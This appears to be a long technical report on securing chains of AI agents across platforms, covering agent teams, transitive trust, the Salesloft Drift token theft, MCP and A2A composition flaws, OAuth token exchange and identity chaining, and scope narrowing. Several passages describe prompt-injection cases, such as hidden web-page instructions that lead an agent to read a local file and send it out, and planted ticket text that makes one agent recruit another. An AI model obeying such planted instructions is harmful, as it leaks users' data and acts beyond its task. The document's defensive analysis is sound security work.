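AppOmni also advises dividing agents into teams, each with only the agents needed for one kind of task. If the summarising and record-updating agents had been in different teams, Costello's text could not have made one recruit the other. Unlike a filter, this separation works even if the attack goes unrecognised. The planted text may still mislead the first agent, but the damage is limited to what that agent's team can do.

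Limiting agents to teams makes them less convenient, because an agent that meets an unexpected problem can no longer get help from outside its team. A person has to step in, or an administrator has to plan for the case. The teams also need upkeep, because ServiceNow groups agents automatically when someone deploys them to the same channel. A team can be too broad from the start. If the job is to read fault reports and then update them, the agents that read and write must be on the same team, and supervised execution or limits enforced outside the model must cover the remaining risk. Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026), in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, found that such limits could contain an attack in a chain of four agents even after a model's judgement had failed.

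The same principle helps against a misleading reply. If the financial assistant in Unit 42's demonstration had left market news to a separate agent with no trading tool and no access to the user's portfolio, the research assistant could not have made that agent buy shares. The research assistant could still have sent false news, and the financial assistant might have acted on it.

A ServiceNow team governs only agents on ServiceNow. At Dana's company, an administrator can separate the ticketing agent from other agents on platform B, but that setting does not control which agents it calls on platform C. When another company runs the called agent, the administrator cannot set that agent's teams. More generally, Reid and colleagues write that controls move out of an organisation's reach as its agents start dealing with agents that others govern. The administrator can still decide which outside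 agents the ticketing agent may call and which credentials it carries.

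## How access spreads from one platform to the next

Platform C's administrators assessed platform B, agreed that its ticketing agent could ask for customer files, and gave it a way to log in. Platform B's administrators had similarly approved the purchasing agent on platform A. Nobody at C assessed platform A, but when Dana asks about her pump, C opens a customer's file for a request that began on A.

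Access spreads because each platform assesses only its neighbour. Lotfi and Karim point out that A2A does not carry an identity past the next agent, so each agent knows only its immediate caller. Even if B told C about the purchasing agent, C might be unable to check the claim. *InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for new identity protocols, attributes this to the lack of an authority that agents from different organisations could all rely on.

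If each of ten platforms had to assess the other nine, they would need 90 assessments, most of them for pairs that never connect directly. C avoids this work by relying on B's judgement, but C's security then depends on every caller that B accepts later. If B's administrators later connect a supplier's agent, that agent can start requests that end at C, even though nobody has changed a setting at C.

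### Counting the actions within a caller's reach

These dependencies form a graph in which each agent is a point and an arrow runs from a caller to any agent that accepts its tasks. Here, one arrow runs from the purchasing agent to the ticketing agent, and another from the ticketing agent to the customer-records agent. An attacker who controls one agent can try to reach every agent further along the arrows.

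Suppose, with invented numbers, that the purchasing agent can perform 12 distinct actions, the ticketing agent 150 and the customer-records agent 900. Suppose too that each agent has standing credentials, meaning permissions it holds all the time, whatever task it has been given. An attacker who controls the purchasing agent can then reach at most:

12 + 150 + 900 = 1,062 actions

Answering Dana's question takes few of these actions. An agent at B has to read the fault report and send a request to C, and an agent at C has to read the warranty terms. If both platforms enforce those limits for this task, the attacker can reach 12 + 2 + 1 = 15 actions. The total includes the purchasing agent's own 12 actions because the attacker already controls that agent.

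| Limits in force | Calculation | Most actions within reach |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 + 150 + 900 | 1,062 |
| Two actions at B, none at C | 12 + 2 + 900 | 914 |
| One action at C, none at B | 12 + 150 + 1 | 163 |
| Two actions at B and one at C | 12 + 2 + 1 | 15 |

The limit at B provides little protection by itself, because one of the two permitted actions is the call to C, and C would still carry out any request from the ticketing agent. A company that can limit only one link at first should probably start with the agent that can do the most.

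Extra arrows can increase an attacker's reach. If the purchasing agent also accepted tasks from the customer-records agent, perhaps to reorder a part, the arrows would form a loop, and an attacker who started at any of the three agents could reach up to 1,062 actions. Without the loop, an attacker who starts at the customer-records agent can reach only that agent's own 900 actions.

The figure of 1,062 is an upper bound because it assumes that every agent does whatever its caller asks. The ticketing agent may offer callers only a few of its 150 actions. Its login at C may not cover all 900 actions there, and some actions may need a person's approval. The attacker's request also passes through two language models, either of which might refuse it or reword it into something harmless.

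However, the bound applies only to the graph as drawn, and an attacker may be able to change the graph. In the ServiceNow flaw CVE-2025-12420, one action was enough to create an administrator account that could do far more than the agent that created it. Administrators can also miss arrows that already exist, such as those that Copilot Studio's sharing setting allows by default. Lotfi and Karim describe another hidden route in A2A. The identifier that groups related tasks has no owner, so any authenticated caller who obtains a valid one may be able to read the earlier conversation or plant text that affects later tasks.

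Counting actions is also a poor measure of the harm they could do. "Read a customer's file" is one action whether it covers one customer or all of them. For Dana's question, the limit at C is much more useful if it specifies the customer as well as the action.

### The Salesloft Drift breach

In August 2025, thieves used access tokens held by Salesloft, a sales software vendor, to enter the Salesforce data of many other companies. These companies had used OAuth to connect their Salesforce records to Salesloft's product Drift, which includes an AI chat agent that identifies promising sales enquiries. Drift stored the token from each connection.

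The intrusion had begun months earlier, according to Salesloft's summary of an investigation by Google's security firm Mandiant, quoted by SecurityWeek. From March to June 2025, an intruder had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service for storing source code. The intruder downloaded material, added a guest user and explored the Salesloft and Drift systems. They then entered Drift's Amazon Web Services cloud environment and took the tokens for customers' integrations.

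These were bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them, so the thieves did not need a customer's password or any help from Drift's chat agent. The thieves used the tokens from 8 August until at least 18 August, according to Google's account of the breach, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). They counted records of several types, including accounts, users, sales opportunities and support cases, and exported large volumes of data. They also deleted their query jobs, but this did not affect the logs, so customers could still investigate.

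**The attackers stole tokens, and no agent deceived another.** Salesforce accepted the tokens because they were genuine, and Google states that the breach did not result from a flaw in the core Salesforce platform. Google's list of technical traces includes common Python libraries for sending web requests, which suggests that the attackers used ordinary scripts. The headline of CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree* links the thefts to a "third-party AI agent", which describes the product correctly but could suggest that the agent itself had gone wrong.

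#### How many organisations, and which services

The figure of 700 victims comes from Google, which told The Hacker News (2025) in August that it knew of more than 700 "potentially impacted" organisations. By early September, 22 companies had confirmed that the breach affected them, according to The Hacker News. The true number is probably between the two, since some companies may not have investigated or may not have had to disclose what they found.

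Some later reports omit the word "potentially". Kolhe (2026), in *AI Security*, writes that the breach exposed more than 700 companies and gave the attackers access to as many trust domains. Kolhe leads work on AI agents at Okta, which sells identity software, and the article promotes the kind of shared controls that Okta is developing. It also lists Google Workspace, Google's email and office service, as the first of the 700 domains. Google, however, reported that on 9 August the thieves used tokens from a separate integration, Drift Email, to read email in a very small number of Workspace accounts. It said they could reach only accounts that customers had connected to Drift, and that Workspace itself was not compromised.

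The stolen data could also have given the thieves access to other systems. Google judged that they mainly wanted credentials, because they searched the exported data for passwords, Amazon access keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Cloudflare, which provides internet infrastructure, found 104 of its API tokens in the data stolen from it. It replaced them all, and reported no suspicious use of them and no compromise of its services. Decipher's *Cloudflare Details Salesloft Drift Breach* (2025) reports that this data came from support cases and included the text of customers' correspondence. A token pasted into a support case creates a path to another system that administrators won't find in a list of approved connections.

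Help Net Security's *Cloudflare confirms data breach linked to Salesloft Drift supply chain compromise* lists Zscaler, Palo Alto Networks, SpyCloud and Tanium among the other companies whose Salesforce data the thieves reached. Each had relied on a supplier to keep a credential safe. All four sell security products, so a lack of basic security knowledge is unlikely to explain the breaches.

#### How the companies cut off access

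On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of the Drift application's active access tokens and the refresh tokens it used to obtain new ones. This stopped the thieves from reaching any customer's Salesforce data through Drift, without each customer having to act. Salesforce also removed Drift from its app marketplace.

Google had to secure Workspace separately. It confirmed the theft of the email tokens on 28 August, revoked them and switched off the connection between Workspace and Drift. It also told Drift's customers to treat every token stored in or connected to the product as potentially compromised. SecurityWeek reported that Salesforce restored its connection with Salesloft's software on 7 September.

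Kolhe argues that the breach exposed the lack of a shared way to revoke credentials across trust domains. The Workspace tokens support that argument, because revoking Drift's access at Salesforce did not end its access at Google. His other example is the delay in alerting Cloudflare. Computing's *Cloudflare and Zscaler hit in latest Salesloft Drift supply chain attack* reports that Cloudflare first received an alert on 23 August, three days after the revocation. Kolhe presents those days as a dangerous gap, but this example is weaker because Decipher dates the theft at Cloudflare to 12–17 August, before the revocation. An earlier alert would have helped Cloudflare replace its 104 tokens sooner, but it would not have kept the support cases private.

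Narrower permissions might have protected Cloudflare better. A tool that sorts sales enquiries has no obvious need to read support correspondence. If a customer had been able to limit Drift to sales records, the stolen token would have given access to much less data.

In the graph, Drift is a hub with an arrow to each customer. Each added customer makes Drift's stored tokens more valuable to a thief, though it gives the other customers no access to that customer's data. A platform that runs agents for many companies is also a hub, and its customers share a dependence on it even though they never exchange a task.

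### When two protocols meet in one agent

Access can also spread without a stolen credential. MCP's rules cover how the ticketing agent reads a fault report, and A2A's rules cover how it sends a task to platform C. Neither covers the step in between, when the agent's model turns text from the report into that task.

Suppose platform B requires a person's approval before any of its tools emails a customer's file. Platform C accepts tasks from B's agents, and C's customer-records agent can send email without approval. If B's ticketing agent asks the customer-records agent to email the file, the file leaves the company without anyone's approval, even though both platforms followed their own rules.

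*AgentRFC* (Zheng and Zhang, 2026) describes this kind of detour as a confused deputy. It violates what the paper calls composition safety, which means that a protection that holds within each protocol should still hold when something connects the two. Cryptography researchers had shown before AI agents existed that protocols that are secure on their own can fail when combined.

To look for such failures, Zheng and Zhang used model checking. They wrote each protocol's rules as a small set of states and permitted steps, added an attacker, and joined pairs of protocols through a shared component, or bridge. Software then tried every sequence of steps within a fixed size limit, looking for one that broke a safety rule. One rule concerns delegation:

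permissions that A delegates to B ⊆ permissions that A holds

A rule that lets an agent hand over only permissions it already has is sensible, but it would not by itself reduce the 1,062 actions in the example. The purchasing agent doesn't hand any permissions to the ticketing agent, which uses its own.

Zheng and Zhang tested 21 composition rules across five combinations of protocols, and 20 of the rules failed. The worst case was a chain of tool servers, in which a client connects to one server that passes the client's requests to a second. All five rules for that arrangement failed. The client trusts the second server because it trusts the first, and cannot check the second itself. Zheng and Zhang call these findings preliminary, and their models contain only two or three agents.

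In a larger study that followed in June, *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checked eight protocol combinations against 43 requirements and found sequences that broke 30 of them. The combination of MCP and A2A failed seven of nine requirements. In one sequence, an attacker's text passes through an MCP tool into the bridge between the protocols, which then gives an agent on the A2A side more authority than that agent was originally granted. Neither protocol's audit records contain the whole path, because the bridge lies outside both.

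Each protocol contributes a weakness to this sequence, so the attack does not arise solely from combining them. MCP's specification requires servers to clean the output of their tools, but five injected texts passed through its reference software unchanged. A2A's specification sets no limits on what an agent may delegate onward. The researchers confirmed both weaknesses in real software, but they had no production bridge between the two protocols to test, so they showed the combined attack only in their model. They used version 0.3.25 of A2A's software, which predates the stable release.

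The evidence is better for combinations of MCP servers. Zheng and colleagues reproduced four failures on real software with chained servers. They also describe an attack published by Snyk Labs, in which one server fetched a web page containing hidden instructions. The agent followed the instructions, using a second server to read a local file and the first to send the contents out. Each server did what it was built to do, so testing either one alone could have missed the problem.

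Verified identities did not prevent these failures. The Agent Network Protocol has the strongest built-in identity checks of the five protocols in the study, but when the researchers joined it to MCP, three of four requirements failed. The result was the same with A2A. An agent can prove its identity and still pass on a stranger's instructions or ask for more than its task requires.

The researchers wrote the requirements, and many go beyond what the specifications demand, so the share that failed does not measure how often companies' systems fail. That share also depends on which requirements the researchers chose to include. The chained servers failed five of five rules in March and five of seven in June. The two papers share two authors, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

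The more lasting finding may be that none of the specifications makes anyone responsible for securing the bridge. A researcher who finds a flaw there may have nobody to report it to, since the MCP server, the A2A software and the receiving platform can all be working as intended. For the ticketing agent, platform B's administrators are best placed to act. They could use software outside the model to block any request to C for a file that doesn't belong to the customer named on the ticket. The text of a fault report could still mislead the model, but the agent could not then open another customer's file.

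### The record of attacks between vendors

As of October 2026, there appears to be no public record of a confirmed attack in which one vendor's agent accepted a false identity and another vendor's agent then acted on it. Each case that people cite as an example lacks some part of that description.

Kolhe describes ForcedLeak, a flaw in Salesforce's Agentforce that could have let text in a customer record make an agent send data to an outside address. Salesforce has since restricted the addresses its agents can send to. Lotfi and Karim describe postmark-mcp, an email tool for agents that worked properly for fifteen releases. The next release added one line of code that secretly copied every outgoing message to an attacker.

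| Case | Real attack or test | What crossed between systems | Did anyone mislead an agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BodySnatcher | Researcher's demonstration | Nothing beyond one ServiceNow instance | Yes, about who was calling |
| Agent session smuggling | Laboratory demonstration | Requests between two test agents | Yes, through the agent it had called |
| ForcedLeak | Reported flaw, since fixed | Salesforce data could reach an outside address | Yes, through text in a record |
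| Salesloft Drift | Real attack | Stolen tokens opened Salesforce and some Workspace email | No |
| postmark-mcp | Real attack | Copies of email went to an attacker | No, the tool's own code copied them |

The Salesloft Drift breach comes closest to an attack that spreads between agents on different platforms. Salesforce treated the thieves' requests as coming from the Drift application, so a false identity did cross from one vendor to another. But the thieves used the application's identity to query a database directly, and no agent accepted a task from them or passed one on.

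Larger numbers in the literature usually count something other than attacks that passed from one vendor's agents to another's. Lotfi and Karim cite 99 published vulnerabilities related to MCP in 2025, but that figure does not show how many were exploited. Zou and colleagues mention a campaign with more than 824 malicious agent skills and over 30,000 installations of the agent software OpenClaw that were open to the internet.

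Risk ratings need the same care. In *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols*, Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues (2026) compare MCP, A2A and two other protocols by multiplying a likelihood from 1 to 3 by an impact from 1 to 3. They based both numbers on the protocols' designs because, they explain, the protocols were too new and too little used in public for them to rely on incident data. They report that A2A sets no strict expiry for tokens used in sensitive operations, and that its tokens typically grant more than a task needs, which would push a real deployment towards the 1,062 end of the example. But a "high" rating on their scale is an expert judgement and can't be converted into a number of attacks per year.

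There may have been few attacks, since companies have only recently begun to connect agents from different vendors, and a thief who can steal a working token has little reason to try anything more complicated. Attacks may also have happened without anyone recognising them. If an impostor on platform A sent a request through the ticketing agent, platform C's log would probably show an ordinary request from that agent.

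## How proof of the user and the agent is carried between platforms

When the ticketing agent needs a customer's file, platform B can log in to platform C under its own name. C can then identify B but not who began the task, which could be Dana, one of her colleagues or an impostor on platform A. C therefore has to treat all of B's requests alike. It cannot check whether Dana is allowed to see the file, and its administrators cannot block the purchasing agent without also blocking every other agent that works through B.

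A signed token from an authority that C already accepts is better evidence than B writing Dana's name into the request. With only the name, C would depend on information supplied by the caller, which was the weakness in ServiceNow's providers.

### Impersonation and delegation

Programs usually get such a token through OAuth token exchange, trading a token they hold for a new one. The standard *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, distinguishes impersonation from delegation. In impersonation, the new token identifies only the user, so the ticketing agent would hold a token for Dana, and C could not tell the agent's requests from hers. In delegation, the token names both Dana, whose rights are in use, and the agent using them.

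Impersonation is useful for older applications that support only user accounts, because they can accept an impersonation token without changes. The token can still be limited to a short time or a few actions. But if C's log shows that Dana opened 400 files overnight, nobody can tell from that log whether she or an agent opened them.

A program that sends only the user's token can obtain only an impersonation token. For delegation, it also sends its own token, called the actor token. The authorization server still decides whether to issue a token that names both the user and the program.

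### Dana's token at platform C

Suppose first that the company has one authorization server that issues tokens for all three platforms. Dana signs in on platform A. The purchasing agent sends the server her token and its own, and names platform B as the destination. The server checks both tokens and confirms that the agent may act for Dana, a permission her token can state. It then issues a new token for use at B.

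The ticketing agent repeats the exchange. It sends the server the token it has just received and its own, and names platform C. Simplified, the result looks like this:

```
{
  "issuer":   "company-login",
  "subject":  "dana-4417",
  "audience": "platform-c-records",
  "expiry":   "10:01",
  "actor": {
    "subject": "ticketing-agent",
    "actor": {
      "subject": "purchasing-agent"
    }
  }
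}
```

The outer actor is the agent now making the request, and the inner one acted before it. A fourth platform would add another layer.

C first checks the signature with the company server's public key, because without a valid signature anyone could have written the fields. The audience must be C's name, so a token meant for B fails even if its signature is genuine. C also compares the expiry with its clock. In an example from Jones and colleagues, the token lasts one minute. C then finds the subject's account, applies Dana's permissions, and checks that the ticketing agent may request files for other people.

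C must not use the inner actor in this decision, because Jones and colleagues treat earlier actors as information only. If C's administrators learn that an attacker controls the purchasing agent, they can see its name in the token, but under the standard they may not reject the request for that reason. The authorization server can refuse the exchange earlier, when the ticketing agent asks for its token, because the token the agent hands in still names the purchasing agent as the current actor.

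The server should also authenticate any program that requests a token exchange. Otherwise, anyone who steals one token can exchange it for tokens to other services and use them to move laterally.

Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that the token exchange standard has no common rules for preserving, extending, disclosing and validating a list of actors over several exchanges. They propose six ways to do so, which differ partly in how much of the list each recipient sees. McGuinness (2026) adds in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that different kinds of token have no consistent way to represent an actor or its type. Two products that support token exchange can therefore look for the ticketing agent's name in different places.

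### Making one company's token acceptable to another

The three platforms more often have an authorization server each, and C has no reason to accept a token that B's server issued for use on B. Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues (2026), in *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains*, solve this with an intermediate token called an authorization grant. The call from B to C then takes these steps:

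1. The ticketing agent finds C's authorization server, either from information that C publishes or from a list its administrators keep.
2. It asks B's authorization server to exchange the token it holds for a grant addressed to C's server.
3. B's server checks the request and signs the grant.
4. The agent presents the grant to C's server.
5. C's server verifies the signature with B's public key, confirms that the grant is addressed to it, and identifies Dana. If it cannot identify her, it must refuse. Otherwise, it issues an access token of its own.
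6. The agent uses that token to call the customer-records agent.

This benefits C because its agents and databases need to accept tokens only from C's own server. Only that server needs B's keys, and it can apply C's rules before it issues a token. Either server can also translate Dana's identifier on B into her identifier on C, so the two platforms don't need to use the same one.

Schwenkschuster and colleagues recommend addressing each grant to a single server. If B's server addressed one grant to both C and a supplier's platform, the supplier could present it to C and obtain a token for Dana's data. Anyone who holds a grant can use it, including a thief, so the draft suggests making grants expire quickly or work only once, and checking who presents them. It also recommends that B's server confirm that the agent requesting a grant is entitled to the token it submits, because a thief could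 otherwise use a token stolen on B to get into C.

The same protocol runs at every boundary. A's server signs a statement of Dana's identity for B, and B's server then signs one for C. C can check the name it receives, but it verifies only B's signature, not A's, so it still depends on B's operator to be honest and careful. Anyone who takes over B's authorization server can obtain grants for any employee that C recognises.

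The record may also omit the agents. The draft treats the user and the granted authority as information C needs, but it makes information about intermediate services optional and sets no format for it. The draft's sample grant contains an issuer, a user, an audience and two timestamps, but no actor. A developer who copied the sample would give C information about Dana but none about the purchasing agent.

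Companies sometimes leave out details deliberately, because they may not want partners to see how their internal systems fit together. *OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens & HITL* (DeCock, 2026) describes a proposal for companies that use transaction tokens, which record who began a task and for what purpose as it moves between internal services. Before the task leaves the company, the authorization server exchanges this token for a grant that contains only what the partner is allowed to receive. This protects the company's privacy, but anyone investigating an incident won't find the removed details in the partner's log.

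### Cross App Access and the shared login service

Employees at Dana's company probably sign in to all three platforms through one identity provider, an advantage that two unrelated companies lack. Under ordinary OAuth, the user approves a connection between two applications on a screen and the applications then communicate directly, so the identity provider has no record of the connection.

*Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) brings the identity provider into the connection, a pattern known as Cross App Access. When Dana signs in to platform A, the identity provider gives A a signed statement of who she is. A returns the statement to the provider and requests a grant addressed to B's authorization server. If the company's policy allows A to reach B for Dana, the provider issues the grant, which A can exchange for an access token at B's server.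 Dana does not have to approve anything on a screen. B's server still applies its own rules and can refuse to issue the token.

This is stronger than chaining alone in two ways. First, B receives Dana's identity from the company's identity provider, which B already relies on for logins, so a compromised server at A could not invent a user. Second, the grant must contain the identifier under which the calling application is registered with B. However, if A registers once for all its agents, B can use that identifier to recognize A but not the specific agent that is calling.

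B still has to match the grant to an account. Parecki and colleagues let it use a stable identifier, an email address or other fields. An email address is less dangerous here than in BodySnatcher because the identity provider has signed it, but a successor who is given Dana's address could still get into her account. An identity provider that serves many companies may give the same identifier to users at two of them, so B then has to compare the issuer, the company and the user together.

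The second call is harder because the draft describes the caller as an application acting for a signed-in user, and Dana has signed in to A but may never have opened B. The ticketing agent may then have no signed statement about her to present to the identity provider. B could fall back on general chaining, but then C would again rely on B to identify Dana. A company that plans to use Cross App Access for a chain of agents should test the second call as well as the first.

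### Where the standards stood in October 2026

| Subject | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Token exchange | Jones and colleagues | Published as a Proposed Standard |
| Identity chaining | Schwenkschuster and colleagues | Approved, and waiting for an editor before publication as a Proposed Standard |
| Identity assertion grant (Cross App Access) | Parecki and colleagues | Working-group draft of May 2026, due to expire on 22 November |
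| Transaction tokens between companies | DeCock | Individual draft, revised in summer 2026 |
| Verifiable lists of actors | Prasad and colleagues | Individual draft of June 2026, due to expire on 17 December |
| Consistent description of actors | McGuinness | Individual draft of April 2026, due to expire on 1 November |

A Proposed Standard is the first level of IETF standard. Drafts expire after six months unless their authors renew them, so an approaching expiry date does not mean the work has stopped. A working group has agreed to develop the drafts on identity chaining and the identity assertion grant, whereas an individual draft represents only its authors.

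Identity chaining is already in use to some extent. The IETF working group reports many implementations, including Keycloak 26.5, an open-source login server. DeCock, whose employer Duende sells a competing product, writes that developers can already build the flow into that product but does not commit to formal support.

A company can therefore rely on token exchange now, and the rules for carrying a user's identity between companies are unlikely to change much. The rules for naming agents are much less settled because they depend on two individual drafts. A company that wants both agents in C's log should get the three vendors to agree in writing on the format.

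### What vouches for the agent

A token that names "ticketing-agent" is only as good as the process that gave the agent its name. Several kinds of identity could fill that place:

| Identity | What it attests | Outside the issuer's trust domain |
|---|---|---|
| SPIFFE identity document | A particular running program, on infrastructure that the issuer controls | An outsider can check the signature but not the infrastructure |
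| Microsoft Entra Agent ID | An agent that has a record in a company's Microsoft directory | Useful only where the receiving platform has agreed to accept Entra |
| Decentralized identifier | Control of a private key | Anyone can check it, but it does not show whether the holder deserves trust |

SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) gives programs identities automatically. Its companion software, SPIRE, checks where and how a program is running and issues it a signed document that soon expires and is replaced. Two programs can use these documents to authenticate each other without a stored password or API key. If the ticketing agent runs as several copies, each can have its own document, so administrators could stop one copy without affecting the rest.

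South explains why this works less well between companies. SPIRE can verify a program's identity because SPIRE's operator knows and controls the servers the program runs on. Platform C cannot inspect B's servers. If B shares its public keys, C can confirm that B issued the document, but must rely on B's claim about what the program is. South also argues that an agent's identity should include its model, version and capabilities, because knowing which program is running does not tell the receiver how it is likely to behave. None of this identifies Dana, so SPIFFE can supply the actor in a token but not the subject.

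Vendors' identity systems, such as Entra Agent ID and a similar product from Okta, are meant to let administrators find, approve and audit agents much as they do employees. An agent's identity can outlast any running copy of the agent and gives the company one record to disable. However, Copilot Studio automatically gives every new agent an Entra identity, so having one does not show that anybody has reviewed the agent. In October 2025, South found that these systems worked together only to a limited extent. Microsoft's products may therefore accept an Entra identity that Salesforce will not recognize until somebody configures it to.

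Decentralized identifiers are meant for parties that share no authority, so they don't require a login service where both sides are registered. An agent's operator creates a pair of keys and an identifier linked to them, and the agent proves its identity by signing with the private key. The purchasing agent could then recognise a supplier's agent as the one it dealt with last month.

Anyone can create a decentralized identifier, so on its own it proves very little about a holder the receiver has not dealt with before. The receiver needs someone it trusts to vouch for the holder, which brings back part of the problem the identifier was meant to avoid. Zou and colleagues propose an identity card that ties an agent's identifier to its developer, its code, its operator and the setting in which it runs, with a separate signature for each. An attacker who took over the operator's servers could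 not pass the agent off as another developer's work. They report no measurements or deployment results. An earlier design by the group kept its records on a blockchain, and they concede that transaction delays, fees and the need for a shared ledger limited where it could be used.

Dana's company has little need for decentralized identifiers in calls among its own three platforms, because all three already accept its identity provider. These identifiers make more sense for an agent from a supplier that shares no login service with the company, provided somebody has vouched for that agent.

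### Tokens that work at only one MCP server

The ticketing agent also sends tokens to its tools. Suppose it uses two MCP servers, one for the ticket database and one for an outside parts catalogue, and both accept tokens from the company's authorization server. If neither checks the token's audience, the catalogue's operator can use the token the agent presents to read tickets. The token is genuine, and the ticket server cannot detect that the wrong party is using it.

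To help prevent a token issued for one server from being used at another, the July 2026 revision of MCP requires the client, here the ticketing agent's software, to name the intended server whenever it requests a token (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Each server must then verify that the token was issued specifically for it. The ticket server would reject a token issued for the parts catalogue.

Model Context Protocol (2025) already required clients to name the target server in its June 2025 revision, so a product that still omits the name is more than a year behind the specification.

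The protection also depends on the authorization server. In MCP, as Agentic AI Foundation explains, this server issues the tokens that the tool server checks, and it may belong to a third party. If it leaves out the target the client requested, the token has no usable audience. A strict tool server will reject that token, and a developer under pressure may be tempted to remove the check to get the connection working.

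Other changes in the July revision deal with clients that use several authorization servers. A client must now check which server a login response came from, if the response includes that information. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the revision also reinforces the rule that a client's credentials belong to the authorization server that issued them. Both measures make it harder for a malicious authorization server to obtain something it could use at an honest one. Descope, an identity vendor, reports that the revision is the first official one to include Enterprise-Managed Authorization.

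Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a client can get the name it uses to request tokens by having an administrator register it in advance, by publishing a description of itself, or by registering itself automatically. Automatic registration is the weakest evidence of identity. South warns that open self-registration produces large numbers of anonymous clients with no link to an accountable person or company.

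Audience restriction stops a token from working on services it wasn't meant for. It would not have prevented the Salesloft Drift thefts from Salesforce, because the stolen tokens were meant for Salesforce and the thieves used them there.

### A correct chain and an unwanted action

Suppose all of this works. C receives a token that names Dana, the ticketing agent and the purchasing agent, with the right audience and a minute left before it expires. But a customer has hidden an instruction in the fault report that makes the ticketing agent ask for another customer's file.

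If Dana has no right to that file, C refuses. This is safer than having B log in under its own name, because C would then release any file that B may read. But if Dana's job lets her see both files, every check succeeds. Likewise, in AppOmni's test with the planted support ticket, a perfect record of delegation would have shown accurately what happened but would not have stopped the attack.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) traces this to two histories behind each action. One records who gave authority to whom, and the other records where the text that prompted the action came from. A delegation token contains only the first. To catch the hidden instruction, C or B would also need a record that the request for the second file came from a customer's words, not from Dana's question.

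A different approach is to declare the purpose of a task before it starts. In *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026), the person or system that starts a task declares which resources and actions the task may involve, and software outside the model compares each action with that declaration. Muruaga tested this software by inserting the attacker's action directly after the agent's first legitimate one, so that the results would not depend on how well a model resists manipulation. Checking actions against the declared purpose reduced the success rate of destructive attacks from 38.6% to 4.0%, and of attacks that manipulate data or settings from 90.5% to 12.1%.

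These are large reductions, but they come from one independent researcher's tests of his own design. The protection also lowered the agents' success at their proper tasks, by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in another. Some attacks will always resemble the permitted task. For example, a declaration that allows the agent to "read customer files" would also allow it to read the second customer's files.

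Somebody also has to write the declaration, since Dana only typed a question about a pump and didn't list the permitted files. Muruaga rules out letting the model infer the purpose while it works, because an attacker could then influence the inference. A company could prepare declarations for its common tasks. The one for warranty questions, for example, could allow access to one ticket and the terms of the customer named on it. A person would still need to decide what to allow for unusual requests.

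Asking Dana is the most direct way to learn what she wants, provided the question describes the action correctly. South discusses an existing standard, Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication, in which the authorization server asks the user for approval on a phone or other device while the agent continues with other work. However, the agent can supply the explanation the user sees, and an agent that has followed a hidden instruction may supply a misleading one.

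DeCock describes a draft that closes this gap, the OAuth Transaction Authorization Challenge. Under the draft, Platform C answers the request for the second file with a signed description of what the agent asked for. The agent has to pass this description to an authorization server, and any change would break the signature. The server asks whoever is entitled to approve the action, such as Dana or a compliance officer, and if they approve, it issues a token for that one operation. C compares the token with its own description before it releases the file.

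To defend against an attack like BodySnatcher, the authorization server could require the real administrator to log in before approving anything. The draft is still at an early stage. It lets C choose which operations need approval, so Dana could still end up approving requests out of habit if the list is long.

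## How delegated authority can be narrowed, tied to its holder and revoked

A token that names Dana and both agents lets platform C apply her permissions. But Dana may be allowed to read hundreds of customer files, and her question about the pump requires only the warranty terms in one of them. If the token gives the ticketing agent all of her authority, an attacker who controls that agent has it too. Scope narrowing, also called attenuation, reduces the permitted actions at each step of the delegation chain.

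### The subset rule

Under the delegation rule that Zheng and Zhang tested, an agent may pass on only authority it already has. Muruaga adds a second limit, the receiver's own role:

receiver's authority = sender's authority ∩ receiver's role

The symbol ∩ means only what both sides have in common. Software outside the model computes the result, so neither agent can gain a larger share through persuasion. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed architecture, extends the rule to time and budgets. A grant must end no later than the grant it came from. If an agent divides a task among several others, their combined budgets must not exceed what remains of its own.

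With invented limits, the grant for Dana's question might shrink in two steps:

| | Records | Actions | Calls | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing agent's grant | This customer's orders, tickets and file | Read, comment | 20 | 10:30 |
| Ticketing agent's role | All tickets and customer files | Read, comment, close | No limit | Never |
| **Ticketing agent's grant** | This customer's tickets and file | Read, comment | 6 | 10:15 |
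| Customer-records agent's role | Every customer's warranty terms and contact details | Read, edit | No limit | Never |
| **Customer-records agent's grant** | This customer's warranty terms | Read | 1 | 10:05 |

At the second step, the rule alone would still have let the customer-records agent read the contact details. They are missing because the ticketing agent requested less authority than it could have. The rule sets only an upper limit, so an agent that passes on all its authority still complies. Muruaga acknowledges that his proof allows authority to stay the same from one step to the next.

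In the first row, the purchasing agent called the ticketing agent because it has no access to fault reports itself, so under a strict subset rule it cannot delegate that access. The company could give it authority that it may delegate but not use. Otherwise, according to *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, the ticketing agent should get a new grant from an independent authority, and the system should not treat that grant as delegated by the purchasing agent.

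None of this helps if the ticketing agent goes on using its standing credentials at platform C.

### Matching permissions between platforms

A program can easily check whether one list of permissions is a subset of another if both lists use the same words. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* points out that reading one customer's case is narrower than reading all support records, but a program can determine this only if somebody has defined how to compare the two permissions. Platform B might have a single permission to view a case and its attachments, while platform C has separate permissions for the record and its attachments. Someone who knows both products has to decide which of C's permissions correspond to B's.

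A single task can involve several such systems. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a design document and then has another agent submit code. The document store and the code repository have separate permission systems. An OAuth token lists what the user approved, but each service decides by its own rules what that approval covers.

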